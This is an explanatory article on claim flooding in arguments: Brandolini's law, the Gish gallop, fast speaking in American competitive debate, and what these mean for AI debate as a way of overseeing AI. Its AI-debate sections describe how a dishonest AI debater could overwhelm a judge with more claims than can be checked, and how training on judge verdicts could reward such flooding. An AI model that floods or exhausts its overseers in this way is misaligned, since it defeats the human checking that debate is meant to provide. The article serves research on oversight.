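# Claim flooding in debate: when making false claims is cheaper than refuting them, and what this means for judging AI debates

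## Why refuting a claim can cost more than making it

Claim flooding means making more claims in an argument than an opponent or a judge can check in the space allowed. It depends on refutation cost asymmetry, meaning that refuting a claim takes more time, words or computation than making it. The best-known form is the Gish gallop, named after the creationist Duane Gish, in which a speaker floods a live debate with claims, with little regard for whether they are true. Researchers who want AI systems to argue against each other in front of a judge now worry about the same tactic.

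A single sentence about polar ice shows how much work refuting a claim can take. In May 2015 the website Infowars opened a story with the claim that updated NASA satellite data showed no significant retreat of the polar ice caps since 1979. In *Can artificial intelligence beat fake news?*, the journalist and fact-checker Borel (2018) described checking it. Borel followed the story's link to a defunct University of Illinois website, emailed the university, and got the address of a researcher who had worked on the site. By phone, the researcher explained that the data had not come straight from NASA, and could not reconcile the claim with what the site used to show. Borel then searched the scientific literature, found a paper on global sea-ice trends and interviewed its author, who said that the measurements show a general retreat. The story had also failed to distinguish Arctic ice from Antarctic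 ice.

Borel timed the whole excerpt, not that sentence alone. Checking its 300 words, in 16 sentences, took six hours, or a little over 22 minutes a sentence. All but two of the sentences were wrong or misleading. An automated checker took about 11 minutes on the same text, but most of its results were irrelevant.

### Brandolini's law and the measured cost of checking

In January 2013, after watching a political talk show, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote on Twitter that the energy needed to refute bullshit is "an order of magnitude bigger than to produce it", or about ten times as much. The remark became known as Brandolini's law. The economist Frédéric Bastiat had made a similar complaint in 1845, writing that a half-truth needs few words and its correction a long, dry dissertation, but Brandolini put a number on it. Williamson (2016), in *Take the time and effort to correct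 misinformation*, expected most scientists who had argued online with pseudoscientists to recognise the law, and urged them to keep correcting falsehoods anyway.

Brandolini's law is an adage, not a result he measured. *Slopaganda* (2025), a paper on propaganda and generative AI, describes his tweet as facetious. In *Brandolini's Law*, a newsletter on the subject, Itamar calls the law a general observation that is sometimes wrong, and prefers the weaker claim that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create.

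In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020), Fan, Piktus and colleagues gave paid online workers 500 claims and a search bar, and asked for a verdict on each claim with at least 20 words of justification. The workers took an average of 8.8 minutes per claim. Graduate-student volunteers took about twice as long and were more accurate. For professionals, the paper cites an earlier range of 15 minutes to one day. These timings cover true claims as well as false ones, and nobody timed how long the claims took to make. If stating a claim takes ten seconds, 8.8 minutes of checking is more than 50 times as long, so there is no reason to treat tenfold as the standard ratio.

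Longer figures for fact-checking time need more careful interpretation. *The Role of Context in Detecting Previously Fact-Checked Claims* (2021) estimates in passing that checking a single nontrivial claim takes anywhere from a day to two weeks. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) reports a median of three days between the peak of a rumour on X (formerly Twitter) and the first published fact-check. This publication delay includes time when nobody was working on the claim.

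The closest thing to a measurement of both costs comes from *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which had seven language models write false or misleading news articles and then had an AI agent with web search check them. The average article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, a ratio of 12.4. This doesn't confirm Brandolini's factor of ten, because the ratio ranged from 3.6 for the most expensive writer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 169 for the cheapest, Grok-4.1-Fast. Nearly all of that spread came from the price of writing, because checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model had written the article. Huang and colleagues estimated the checking cost from the agent's searches and the length of its transcripts, and averaged only over articles that the models had agreed to write.

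All of these figures come from falsehoods that someone tried to refute, which are probably harder to refute than the average falsehood. People rarely bother to refute a silly claim that convinces no one, and fact-checkers choose claims that seem worth checking.

Some false claims are quick to refute. A mathematician can often dismiss an amateur's proof of a famous problem on reaching the first bad line, though the author may have spent months on it. Likewise, a single failing input refutes the claim that a program works on every permitted input, and a computer can confirm the failure by running the program. Showing the flaw then takes almost no effort, but finding it may still take a lot. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models of early 2025 on 324 subtly wrong programs. The best model found a failing input for fewer than 9% of them, although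 the models' ratings implied that they could solve up to about half of the problems from scratch. The set excluded programs that random testing could break, and models have improved greatly since, so the percentage is only of historical interest. The difference between finding a flaw and showing it still matters for debate, because the judge only has to follow the demonstration after the opponent has done the work of finding the flaw.

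### AI debate

AI debate is a method of overseeing AI in which two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 for questions whose answers people cannot reliably check unaided, such as whether a long program contains a hidden flaw. The systems argue within set limits on turns or words, and the judge then picks a winner. Developers can also train the systems by rewarding whichever side the judge picks. If flooding wins debates, this training will tend to produce systems that flood.

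The judge, a person or a weaker AI model, does not know beforehand which side is right. In many experiments it sees only the debate, or the debate and any passages the debaters choose to quote, so it cannot telephone a polar scientist, as Borel did. At most, it can follow a short argument, compare a claim with the reply to it, and notice when a reply is missing.

The honest debater argues for the correct answer, and the dishonest debater argues for a wrong one. The names describe the answers they defend, not their motives, since in an experiment the researchers usually know the correct answer and assign one system to argue for a wrong one. Some designs instead have a proposer, which gives a solution, and a critic, which attacks it. The hope in both cases is that a lie is harder to keep up than to expose when the opponent is equally capable, which is close to the opposite of Brandolini's law.

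### A model of time

Suppose each side may speak for *T* seconds. The dishonest debater needs *a* seconds to make a false claim, and the honest debater needs *r* seconds to refute one. The dishonest debater makes *T*/*a* claims and the honest debater refutes *T*/*r* of them, leaving *T*/*a* − *T*/*r* unanswered.

Let T = 300, a = 10 and r = 60. One side makes 30 claims, the other answers 5, and 25 stand. Now cut both sides to 60 seconds. The dishonest debater makes 6 claims, the honest debater answers 1, and 5 stand. The shorter limit has removed 20 unanswered claims, but five claims in every six are still unanswered. The reason is that the unanswered share is

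1 − (T/r)/(T/a) = 1 − a/r,

and T has dropped out. At any equal time limit the share depends only on how much dearer refuting is than claiming. Brandolini's factor of ten, taken literally, would leave 90% of claims unanswered. If r is no larger than a, the honest debater can answer everything.

Other rules would change the share of claims the honest debater can answer. Capping the dishonest debater at 5 claims would let the honest debater answer all of them in 300 seconds. Alternatively, giving the honest debater 1,800 seconds, six times what the opponent had, would let them answer all 30.

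For simplicity, the model assumes that claims are separate and equally hard to refute, but one reply may refute ten claims that share a false premise, which lowers r for each of them. The model also assumes that the honest debater uses all 300 seconds for refutation. If it used 60 of them to argue for its own answer, it would refute 4 claims and leave 26 unrefuted.

### Three verdict rules

What 25 unanswered claims are worth depends on the verdict rule, which is how the judge turns answered and unanswered claims into a decision.

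Suppose first that the judge counts unanswered claims and the higher count wins. In 300 seconds, a dishonest debater who makes only 5 claims has all of them refuted and scores nothing, while one who makes 30 scores 25. Flooding also helps at the 60-second limit, where 6 claims score 5 and a single claim scores nothing. Under this rule, the honest debater's best strategy is to give up refuting, because in one minute it can refute one opposing claim or make six of its own, assuming that true claims are as quick to state as false ones. Both debaters then spend all their time making claims.

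A judge who weighs all the claims together is harder to predict. Suppose the dishonest debater gains one point for each unanswered claim and loses k points for each refuted one, because a refutation damages the speaker's credibility. If five of 30 claims are refuted, the debater scores 25 − 5k, so flooding helps if k is below 5 and backfires if k is above 5. In general, the break-even value is r/a − 1, which is also the same at every equal time limit. A sensible judge might set k high, reasoning that if all five tested claims were false, the other 25 are probably no better. But the honest debater chose which five to answer, and presumably chose easy targets, so five failures are weaker evidence about the remaining claims than five failures in a random sample would be. How real judges weigh this is an empirical question.

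Under a rule that rejects the whole case if one challenged claim proves false, each extra claim makes the flooder more likely to lose. The honest debater needs to refute only one of the 30 claims, which takes 60 seconds. If every claim independently has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the honest debater can prove in the time available, a one-claim case is rejected 10% of the time, a five-claim case 41% and a thirty-claim case 96%. The time limit matters only if it is under 60 seconds, which is too short for even one refutation. The formal version of this idea in AI debate is the single-step challenge, in which the opponent picks one step of an argument and the verdict depends on that step alone.

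The rejection rule suits a chain of reasoning in which each step needs the one before, because one broken step leaves the conclusion unsupported. But when the reasons are independent, an honest debater with 29 good reasons and one careless error would have the whole argument rejected. The rule also assumes that the honest debater can find a flaw to challenge, and that the judge can recognise the flaw once someone points to it.

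### Exhausting the opponent and exhausting the judge

A judge can also run out of time, even with no opponent present. In 2019 the open-source project curl, which makes a widely used data-transfer program, began paying outsiders to report security flaws. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) its founder, Daniel Stenberg, complained of a stream of worthless reports, many of them written with AI. He roughly estimated that each report took three or four people half an hour each, and sometimes as long as three hours, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week, and some team members had perhaps three hours a week to give. Only about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities.

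The project closed the payment scheme on 1 February 2026. By April, according to Stenberg in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), false reports were no longer a problem, and 15–16% of submissions were confirmed vulnerabilities. But reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, so maintainers were still overloaded despite the better quality, and Stenberg expected the overload to get worse.

A remedy for one kind of exhaustion can worsen the other. Giving the honest debater the 1,800 seconds needed to answer all 30 claims would also give the judge 35 minutes of argument to follow, up from 10. Cutting both sides' time equally helps the judge but doesn't change the share of claims the honest debater leaves unanswered. Suppose the judge has five minutes after the debate to check unanswered claims, at 60 seconds each. If each side had 300 seconds to debate, the judge can check only 5 of the 25 unanswered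 claims, but if each side had 60 seconds, only 5 are unanswered and the judge can check them all.

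## Duane Gish's debates on creation and evolution

Duane Gish was an American biochemist who spent much of his career arguing in public that evolution had not happened. He had a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, and was associate director, later vice-president, of the Institute for Creation Research in San Diego, which presents biblical creation as science. Education Week's *Creationism Debate Planned For TV and State Legislatures* (1981) described him as a widely known lecturer and the author of several books, including *Evolution? The Fossils Say No!* By 1994 he had debated well over 300 times, according to *Debating the ICR's Duane Gish* (Trott, 1994), an eyewitness report on one of the debates.

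Gish often won his debates. In October 1981 he faced Russell Doolittle, a protein chemist, at television preacher Jerry Falwell's college in Virginia. Christianity Today's *How am I going to face my wife?* (1981) reported that Doolittle admitted he had lost badly and said he was devastated. Falwell planned to spend up to half a million dollars broadcasting the debate.

### Fifteen minutes at Auburn

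Kenneth Saladin, a biologist at Georgia College, debated Gish at Auburn University in Alabama on 10 May 1988, before about 800 people. He transcribed both sides from tape and published the text with notes. According to Saladin (1988), in *Evolution vs. Creationism*, each man had 45 minutes to open, 15 for a first rebuttal, 5 for a second and 5 to close, with half an hour of audience questions before the closing statements. Gish spoke second in every round.

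Partway through Gish's *First Rebuttal for the Negative*, he said that Saladin had mentioned the Grand Canyon. In roughly a minute and a half he then made these claims:

- Evolutionists believe that the Kaibab Plateau, the canyon's upper level, rose 65 million years ago.
- They believe that the Colorado River began only four million years ago.
- The river would therefore have had to climb 10,000 feet and go over the top to cut the canyon.
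- Evolutionists cannot explain how the canyon formed.
- The bottom of the canyon has no fossils, and then the Cambrian rocks are suddenly full of them.
- The canyon walls contain no transitional forms.
- The canyon holds tremendous evidence of vast catastrophes.

Saladin later searched the transcript and found no sign that he had mentioned the Grand Canyon. In his notes, he answered the claim about the climbing river by saying that the plateau began to rise about nine million years ago, when the river was already there, and that the river cut down about as fast as the land rose. He took this from a 1977 book on the geology of national parks. Geologists have since moved closer to Gish's dates. Most now think that the river took its present course through the canyon five or six million years ago, and that at least part of the uplift is far older. The real flaw is in Gish's third claim, because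 a river younger than a plateau doesn't have to climb it. It can spill over from a lake, cut back into the plateau from the lower side, or join up canyons that earlier rivers had carved. A sound answer therefore needed the right dates, a mechanism and enough geology for the audience to follow both. Saladin, who studied invertebrate behaviour, had about two months to write his notes and still disputed the dates rather than the third claim.

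The whole 15-minute speech drew 25 numbered notes, which together are longer than the speech, though far less than ten times as long. Their length doesn't reflect most of the work behind them. Saladin's *First Rebuttal for the Affirmative* describes checking one quotation that Gish often used to suggest that the geologist Derek Ager thought evolution had been debunked. Saladin could not find the paper, and librarians on two campuses told him that the journal did not exist. He wrote to Ager, who replied that Gish had the journal's name and the year wrong, and enclosed the right paper. The quoted sentence was about particular fossil lineages that Ager had learned as a student. Ager added that creationists had misunderstood and misrepresented him.

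In his five-minute *Second Rebuttal for the Affirmative*, Saladin told the audience that he could answer only "a small fraction" of what Gish had said, and offered to mail written answers to anyone who left an address. In his *Second Rebuttal for the Negative*, Gish took advantage of what Saladin had left unanswered by pointing out that Saladin had not attacked Michael Denton, a critic of evolution whom Gish had cited, and asking the audience why not.

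### How the tactic got its name

Eugenie Scott, an anthropologist, ran the National Center for Science Education, an American group that defends the teaching of evolution. Scientists often phoned her for advice about debating creationists, and in *Debates and the Globetrotters*, Scott (1994) mostly advised them not to do it. The title compares the scientist to the team that plays the Harlem Globetrotters, because the crowd has come to see the other side show off and hardly notices when the scientist scores. Scott used "Gish Gallop" for a format in which the creationist could speak for 45 minutes or an hour, making errors that the opponent had no hope of refuting within the rules.

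Gish's opponents were at a disadvantage partly because the topic was so broad. A debate on evolution could range from astrophysics to molecular genetics, and no scientist is expert in all of it. Gish had little to defend. At Auburn he argued almost entirely against evolution, and Saladin complained that he had still heard no positive evidence for a young Earth. When opponents attacked creationist beliefs, Gish could disown them. In the debate Trott watched, at Kutztown University in March 1994, the astronomer Carlson Chambliss spent much of his opening on the physics of Henry Morris, the institute's president, and Gish replied that the debate was not about Morris's beliefs.

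Replies took longer because the audience were not experts. In Scott's example, a speaker notes that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould said the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. Gould was writing about the pace of evolution, so the quotation is no evidence that evolution didn't happen, but explaining this takes much longer than quoting him. The scientist replying also has to explain why a famous scientist's word does not settle the matter. Both sides had equal speaking time, and nobody was there to check sources. Scott thought that even if a debater refuted several claims, listeners would say "Yeah, but" and name one he had missed.

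Many listeners had also already made up their minds. Trott estimated that the Kutztown audience included fewer than 30 of Chambliss's students and perhaps 10 or 15 colleagues, among thousands of people who had apparently come by bus from local churches. So the applause in these accounts is poor evidence of how many people the flood of claims persuaded.

### What scientists tried

Scott proposed a narrower debate as a remedy. The creationist would speak for 10 minutes on one agreed topic, such as intermediate fossils, the opponent would reply for 5, and the creationist would have 2 more. Then they would swap roles. The first speaker still gets more than twice as long to make claims as the opponent gets to answer them, so under the time model, these time limits don't protect the opponent. The agreed topic does help, because the opponent can prepare for it and the speaker can't switch to another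 subject. Scott wrote that the institute had refused this format whenever anyone offered it.

Karl Fezer, a biologist, got Gish to accept a compromise format in 1992, which he described in the National Center for Science Education's *Creation/Evolution* (1993). Each man had two 20-minute turns. Fezer could then put at least four challenges of up to five minutes each, with the same time for each answer, after which Gish had 40 minutes for challenges of his own. Fezer's first challenge contained half a dozen pieces of evidence that whales descend from land animals, but he ended it by asking whether the fossil whale *Basilosaurus* was a reptile or a mammal.

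Gish repeated his arguments, so preparation worked better than Scott's pessimism suggests. William Thwaites and Frank Awbrey, biologists at San Diego State University, spent several months in the library before their first debate with Gish and Morris in 1977. In the same issue of *Creation/Evolution*, they describe making a set of slides for every creationist argument they could find, usually with the claim on one slide, the facts on another and a conclusion on a third. After the Doolittle debate, *Answers to the Standard Creationist Arguments* (1982) replied to the points Gish had made there. Saladin had debated Gish once before, in 1984, and came to Auburn with a written rebuttal and a card file for answering anything new. He also brought the books and papers that Gish usually quoted, and invited people to compare them with Gish's versions. In *Saladin's Assessment of the Debate* (1988),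 he reports that the audience's questions were surprisingly hostile to Gish. This is only his own impression, but it is some evidence that a flood of familiar claims can fail.

Saladin also noted that Gish's 1988 speech included a new, long passage on how the monarch butterfly's metamorphosis could have evolved. Six years later, at Kutztown, Gish's centrepiece was a challenge to explain how a butterfly could evolve. Chambliss declined to answer because the subject was outside his field.

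Another approach was to concentrate on a single claim. At Tucson in February 1982, the biologist David Milne set up three drawing pads, with a bird's forelimb on the first, a small dinosaur's on the third and nothing on the second. He challenged Gish to fill the blank one with an intermediate form he would accept. Neither Gish nor Morris, who was debating beside him, would draw one. *Creation-Evolution Debates* (Edwords, 1982) points out that the halfway form would have matched *Archaeopteryx*, a fossil that creationists refused to call transitional. Edwords edited the journal that published this and debated Gish himself, so he was hardly neutral. Milne's method still deserves attention because it exposed the standard behind every "no transitional forms" claim, so one exchange applied to many of them.

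The journalist Mehdi Hasan gave similar advice for political debates in 2023. According to Boing Boing's summary (2023), he recommends picking out weak claims to debunk, telling the audience that the flood is a deliberate tactic, and refusing to move on until the opponent has dealt with the rebuttal. His book also stresses preparation so heavily that his interviewer at The Intercept (2023) found it demoralising. Refuting the weakest claim shows that the speaker is careless, but it is little evidence against the strongest one. The audience would learn more from testing a representative claim, or one that the speaker chose as the best. Holding an opponent to a point also requires the right to interrupt. Scott had found that she could stop Gish on the radio and ask what his model predicted, whereas in a formal debate she would have had to wait until he finished.

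Replying in writing, without a time limit, let Saladin answer points he had not addressed on stage and find his own mistakes. One of his slides had shown a family tree that he attributed to the anatomist Charles Oxnard, but when he looked up the paper, the tree was not in it. In his notes, he withdrew the statement he had based on the tree. But he wrote in his *Preface* that he expected relatively few people to read the transcript compared with the number who had heard the debate.

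Many scientists refused to debate. Scott always declined invitations, and Thwaites and Awbrey stopped debating in 1993 after an event that a campus church group had organised for a mostly creationist audience. Edwords objected that a refusal often leaves the creationist to speak unopposed.

### Answering the facts or the technique

Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch, of the University of Erfurt, tested several of these choices in a 2019 paper. They ran six online experiments, five on vaccination and one on climate change, with 1,773 participants in Germany and the United States. Participants first heard or read an interview with someone who rejected the science. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of four conditions: no reply, a reply with the facts, a reply exposing the misleading technique, or both replies. Before and after, they measured participants' attitudes and intentions,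 such as whether they planned to get vaccinated.

In one example, the speaker argues that nobody should have to take a vaccine that is not 100% safe. The factual reply describes the vaccine's safety record and how laboratories check it. The reply that addresses the speaker's technique calls the demand for 100% safety an "impossible expectation", because no medical product, not even aspirin, is completely safe.

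When Schmid and Betsch pooled the experiments, they found that the discussions lowered attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations and intentions by 0.21. Factual replies reduced the damage by 0.21 for attitudes and 0.33 for intentions, and exposing the technique reduced it by 0.31 for both. Using both kinds of reply was not clearly better than using one. Audiences moved furthest towards the science denier when nobody replied, which supports Edwords's case for turning up. But in five of the six experiments the discussion usually did some harm even with a reply, and Schmid and Betsch thought that refusing to take part was better if it would cancel the event.

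These results support exposing a technique, but the experiments differed from a Gish debate. The replies named a specific error and explained it, and none simply objected to the number of claims. The experiments also didn't include a flood of claims. In the printed example, the complaint has about 110 words and the combined reply about 170, so the advocate had room to answer. For a debater facing a flood, the more useful finding may be that most anti-vaccination arguments fall under five topics and use five techniques. Someone who prepares five answers can apply them to many claims, so each refutation takes less effort.

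A witty one-line reply is quicker to give than an explanation, but it seems unlikely to refute a one-line claim. *How do you argue with a science denial meme?* (Little and Sulik, 2025) tested replies to "why are there still monkeys?", a line people use against evolution. American participants, both those who accepted evolution and those who denied it, rated literal explanations as clearer and more persuasive than analogies that mimicked the original line. These ratings don't show whether the replies changed anyone's beliefs.

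### When the accusation is unfair

At Auburn, Saladin looked more like the galloper than Gish did. He showed 96 slides in an hour, about one every 38 seconds, and his opening ranged from the age of the cosmos to embryos. When someone in the audience asked him to slow down, he said there was so much to say for evolution that he couldn't resist fitting in as much as possible. Gish spoke at an ordinary conversational pace, and he could fairly have said that nobody could answer all of Saladin's points in the time. Being accurate would not have exempted Saladin from Scott's later definition of the gallop. The National Center for Science Education (2023) quotes her describing a ton of information, "accurate or not", that the opponent cannot refute in time.

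The case for evolution rests on many independent kinds of evidence, including fossils, anatomy and molecules, and a speaker who offers only one of them makes the case look weaker than it is. If "that's a Gish gallop" counts as an answer, an opponent can dismiss the whole case in a few seconds with an accusation that takes much more work to refute.

A sound case differs from a gallop in how well its claims hold up when someone other than the speaker picks which ones to check. In a sound case, most of the claims checked are correct, and the speaker can explain how each supports the conclusion and withdraws the ones that fail. A galloper's claims keep failing, and he changes the subject or repeats them to the next audience. A single error is weak evidence of which kind of case a speaker is making. Saladin had to withdraw his statement about Oxnard, and Gish made at least one correct claim at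 Auburn, that the biologist Kenneth Miller had wrongly accused him of cutting a word from a quotation. Saladin concedes this in his notes but adds that Miller had already published an apology and a correction, which Gish knew about and did not mention.

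## Fast speaking and unanswered arguments in American competitive debating

Judges in American school and college debating usually follow a convention that an unanswered argument, which debaters call "dropped", counts as conceded, whereas Gish's audiences could decide for themselves what an unanswered claim was worth. The convention gives each side a reason to make more arguments than the other can answer, and many students have learned to talk at two or three times the normal rate to fit more in. They call this "spreading", a blend of "speed" and "reading".

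Spreading grew up in policy debate, in which two teams of two argue over a resolution that changes once a year. The affirmative team proposes a plan and the negative team argues against it. A round lasts about 90 minutes and has eight speeches, two by each student, plus periods of questioning (*OpenDebateEvidence*, 2024). Teams build their cases from "cards". A card is a quotation from a published source, often several pages long, with highlighted passages, a full citation, and a short "tag" stating the claim that the quotation should support (*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, 2025). A debater can read out the tag and a few highlighted lines in seconds, but an opponent who suspects that the source doesn't support the tag has to read the rest. *DebateKG* (2023) says debaters talk fast because policy debate puts little weight on delivery and rewards teams that present as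 much evidence as possible in the time.

### How fast debaters speak

English-speaking adults normally talk at about 120 to 150 words a minute, according to a public-speaking textbook, Macmillan's *Adjust Your Speaking Rate*. Politicians under time pressure can speak much faster. In Language Log's *December debate prosody*, a linguist timed Joe Biden's first answer in a 2019 primary debate at 186 words in 53.3 seconds, or 209 words a minute.

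Estimates for spreading start well above that. McCordick, who had recently won the national high school championship, wrote in *300 Words a Minute, and Going Nowhere* of speeds sometimes above 300 words a minute. A former debater interviewed for the USC Digital Folklore Archives said 300 to 400, and Sounding Out!'s *Easy Listening* (2012) gives up to 400 for highly successful debaters. The highest figure, 450, comes from Corbit's *A Theory-Centered Model of Debate Assessment* (2017), a dissertation critical of the practice. These look like insiders' round numbers rather than counts from recordings. At 350 words a minute, an eight-minute speech holds 2,800 words, compared with 1,200 at the top of the ordinary range.

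Complaints about speed are older than spreading. The 3NR's *Debaters Have Been Criticized For Speaking Too Fast For Over 100 Years* (2020) cites one from a 1918 journal article. Some people credit spreading to a University of Houston team from the late 1960s, although one of the team's two members told Sounding Out! that others had started a couple of years earlier.

### Why the convention matters more than the speed

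The convention is meant to keep the judge's own opinions out of the decision. The *General Debate Judge Guide* notes that students choose neither their topic nor their side. If they say something false, it is the other team's job to point it out, and the judge should treat a dropped argument as valid "even if you personally disagree with it". Bryan Garner, who edits a leading American law dictionary, describes the result in *Argument Talk*, a column for lawyers. He explains that debaters fire off quick points in the hope that the opponent won't have time to answer them all.

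Talking faster helps a flooder less if the opponent can do it too. If both sides in the earlier example talk twice as fast, the number of unanswered claims doubles from 25 to 50, but the share stays at five in every six. If only the flooder speeds up, 55 of 60 claims go unanswered. Either way, the extra claims help only if the judge gives credit for them. A judge who ignored barely argued claims would see little difference between 25 unanswered claims and 55. Researchers expected tournament success to go with faster speech, more evidence and more jargon, but found no support for any of the three. That fits the argument, although the comparison could have missed an advantage if nearly all the teams were already fast.

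The judge accepts a dropped argument as true, but the team that made it still has to show that it matters. If the affirmative team never answers a claim that its rail plan would make some trains late, it can still win, but an unanswered claim that the plan would cause a recession may be enough to defeat the team.

This makes it useful to test many arguments and keep the best. David Cheshier, who directed debate at Georgia State University, described the strategy in a January 2003 magazine column for high school debaters. The negative opens with ten separate positions. The affirmative has eight minutes to reply, or 48 seconds for each position. The negative then drops all but the one or two positions that the affirmative covered worst, and can spend all its remaining time on those. The dropped positions still use up the affirmative's time, even if every one of them was weak.

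### Thirteen minutes answered in five

The affirmative is under the most pressure after the fourth and fifth speeches, both of which the negative gives. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's *2025-2026 High School Unified Manual*, the negative speaks for eight minutes, answers questions for three, and speaks for another five. The affirmative then has one five-minute rebuttal. Debate Central, a teaching site at the University of Vermont, advises the two negative speakers to cover different issues, so the affirmative has 13 minutes of separate material to answer.

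Suppose the negative makes one argument every 20 seconds, and an answer also takes 20 seconds. The negative makes 39 arguments and the affirmative answers 15, leaving 24, or 62%, unanswered. Since an answer takes no longer than an argument here, the whole shortfall comes from the difference in speaking time. If an answer takes 30 seconds, the affirmative answers 10 and leaves 29. To answer all 39, it would have to spend less than eight seconds on each.

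College times are slightly longer, and other formats have smaller gaps:

| Format | Time to make arguments | Time to answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school policy | 8 + 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.6 |
| College policy | 9 + 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 2.5 |
| Lincoln-Douglas, first negative speech | 7 minutes | 4 minutes | 1.75 |
| Lincoln-Douglas, second negative speech | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 2 |
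| Public Forum, widest gap | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 1.5 |

Lincoln-Douglas is a one-on-one format about values, and Public Forum is a shorter team format for general audiences. In all of these formats, both sides get the same total speaking time. For example, each high school policy team has 26 minutes. But equal totals don't guarantee that either side has enough time to reply at a particular point in the debate.

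The calculation overstates the affirmative's difficulty. The negative spends part of its 13 minutes answering what the affirmative has already said, and the affirmative can refer back to its earlier answers instead of repeating them. The affirmative also gives the last speech of the debate. But the negative may raise new issues in the first eight of its 13 minutes, and the affirmative's first chance to answer them is its five-minute rebuttal.

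### How debaters cope

Cheshier thought matching a fast team's speed was usually a mistake, because judges get exasperated with both sides and lower everyone's marks. He preferred to speak noticeably more slowly than the opponent and waste fewer words. In one drill, students repeat a rebuttal with the same arguments in 30 seconds less. He also advised giving a team's four best answers instead of all fifteen it had prepared.

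Debaters also group arguments and answer them together. If the negative gives four reasons Congress would refuse to pay for a rail plan, the affirmative can reply to all four at once by showing that the plan needs no new money. Cheshier recommended more grouping against fast teams, but warned against grouping everything. A general reply can miss an argument in the group that has a different basis.

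Conceding can save even more time. Suppose that the plan pays for railways and ports, and the negative argues that ports fall outside the resolution and that dredging them would ruin fisheries. The affirmative can concede that ports are off the topic and drop them from the plan, which also removes the fisheries argument. Cheshier called drastic simplifications of this kind "disco" and noted that many judges disliked them. Ordinary concessions are less controversial. Ethos Debate's *Collapsing is only scary if you're a building* tells students to announce that they are conceding a point and explain why it shouldn't affect the decision, instead of leaving a gap in the judge's notes.

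An affirmative debater can also make it risky for the negative to abandon an argument by "turning" it, which means claiming that the supposed harm is really a benefit. Suppose the negative says that the plan will raise unemployment, and the affirmative answers that the plan will lower it. If the negative then drops the subject, it concedes a reason to vote for the plan. So a team that opens with ten positions may have to keep defending some of the weak ones.

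### What the rules and judges have done about it

Policy debate allows new arguments only in the first four speeches, called constructives. In the last four, the rebuttals, debaters can only develop or answer arguments already made. This stops either side from starting a new flood when the other has no time left to respond. It also makes early omissions permanent. Ethos Debate explains to students that a debater who let an argument pass has conceded it and can't come back to it two speeches later. A team that runs out of time in its five-minute rebuttal therefore can't answer the arguments it missed in its last speech, even with minutes to spare. This gives teams a stronger reason to flood early.

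Some judges stop writing when they can't follow a speaker, and an argument that isn't in the judge's notes can't win. In principle, that should keep debaters from speaking faster than a judge can understand. In practice, Cheshier wrote, the judge may have caught an argument that the opponent missed, or the reverse, and neither knows what the other heard. He had long urged students to tell the judge that they refused to answer an incomprehensible argument, but had never seen one dare to do it. He thought the vast majority of judges would not vote against a team just for being fast. Debaters now also send their documents to everyone in the room, so judges and opponents can read what they couldn't hear.

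The standing rules of the National Debate Tournament (2026), the main college championship, treat it as misrepresentation to read evidence so unclearly, for competitive advantage, that others can't tell which parts the debater read. The rule doesn't limit speed or the number of arguments. The tournament also chooses judges who are used to fast debates. They must have judged at least nine rounds on the year's topic and published a statement of how they judge. Teams rank them by preference, so a fast team can avoid many of the judges who would object. Judges also have time to think, because speeches, questions and preparation take up to 92 minutes and a preliminary-round decision isn't due until two hours and 45 minutes after the start. If the decision is late, a coin toss decides the round.

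Other reformers started new formats. The high school league introduced Public Forum in 2002 under the name Ted Turner Debate, and Durkee, writing soon after the launch, described its purpose as "audience and media centered debate". Peters quotes a prominent supporter, the coach Donus Roberts, who complained that policy debate was full of code words and that debaters often talked "beyond the speed limit". Public Forum gives each team 13 minutes in all, and neither team speaks twice in a row. But it generally kept the rule that a dropped argument is conceded, according to Vancouver Debate's *Concede (or “Concession”)*. In *A Stand Against Spreading in Debate*, a student describes facing opponents in a Public Forum round who spoke too fast to understand. The format therefore doesn't always prevent fast speaking, though one round can't show how common it is.

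The same thing had happened before. Lincoln-Douglas began partly as a slower alternative to policy debate, but by 2003 one of its coaches, Baldwin, complained that well-informed students lost to opponents who exploited "often inane debate conventions" before insider judges. Corbit describes college associations that similarly broke away in protest and then, one after another, adopted the tactics they had condemned. Judges at first objected to the speed in their written decisions, but came to accept and coach it. Cheshier compared the problem to a tragedy of the commons, because each debater gains by going a little faster and no single judge gains much by resisting.

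A different approach is to give unanswered arguments less weight. Vancouver Debate explains that judges in World Schools and British Parliamentary debating don't always accept a conceded argument. In World Schools, the team that made it must also explain its importance and return to it in later speeches. The American high school league's guide, quoted on the debate blog Decorabilia (2011), similarly told Lincoln-Douglas judges to decide on the central questions "rather than on insignificant dropped arguments". Another reader replied that in their area, both experienced and inexperienced judges treated a dropped argument as conceded.

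Individual decisions show that judges sometimes weigh arguments. A debater writing for Ethos Debate lost 2–1 even though the opponent had left several of the debater's direct answers unrefuted. The debater had spent only about fifteen seconds on each, and the judges thought that was too little to decide the round. In the 2023 final of the National Debate Tournament, one judge thought it might be too much to expect the affirmative to answer every example the negative gave, but still counted it against the affirmative that it had no direct answer to a central group of them. Under a standard like this, fifteen-second arguments count for much less, so debaters have less reason to make thirty of them. The disadvantage is that the decision depends more on the judge's own view of what is important.

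Judges in court also have reasons to disregard a missing reply. Jonathan Massey, who won the college championship in 1985 and became a lawyer, told Garner that pointing out his opponents' dropped arguments never seemed to help him. Judges would come up with better arguments than his opponents had made, because a wrong decision could set a bad precedent. But another judge warned Garner that a court may treat a factual claim as uncontested if nobody answers it. An AI judge can be instructed to take either approach. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) instructed its AI judges to note each dropped argument and consider how far it weakened the side that dropped it.

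### The case for spreading and the case against

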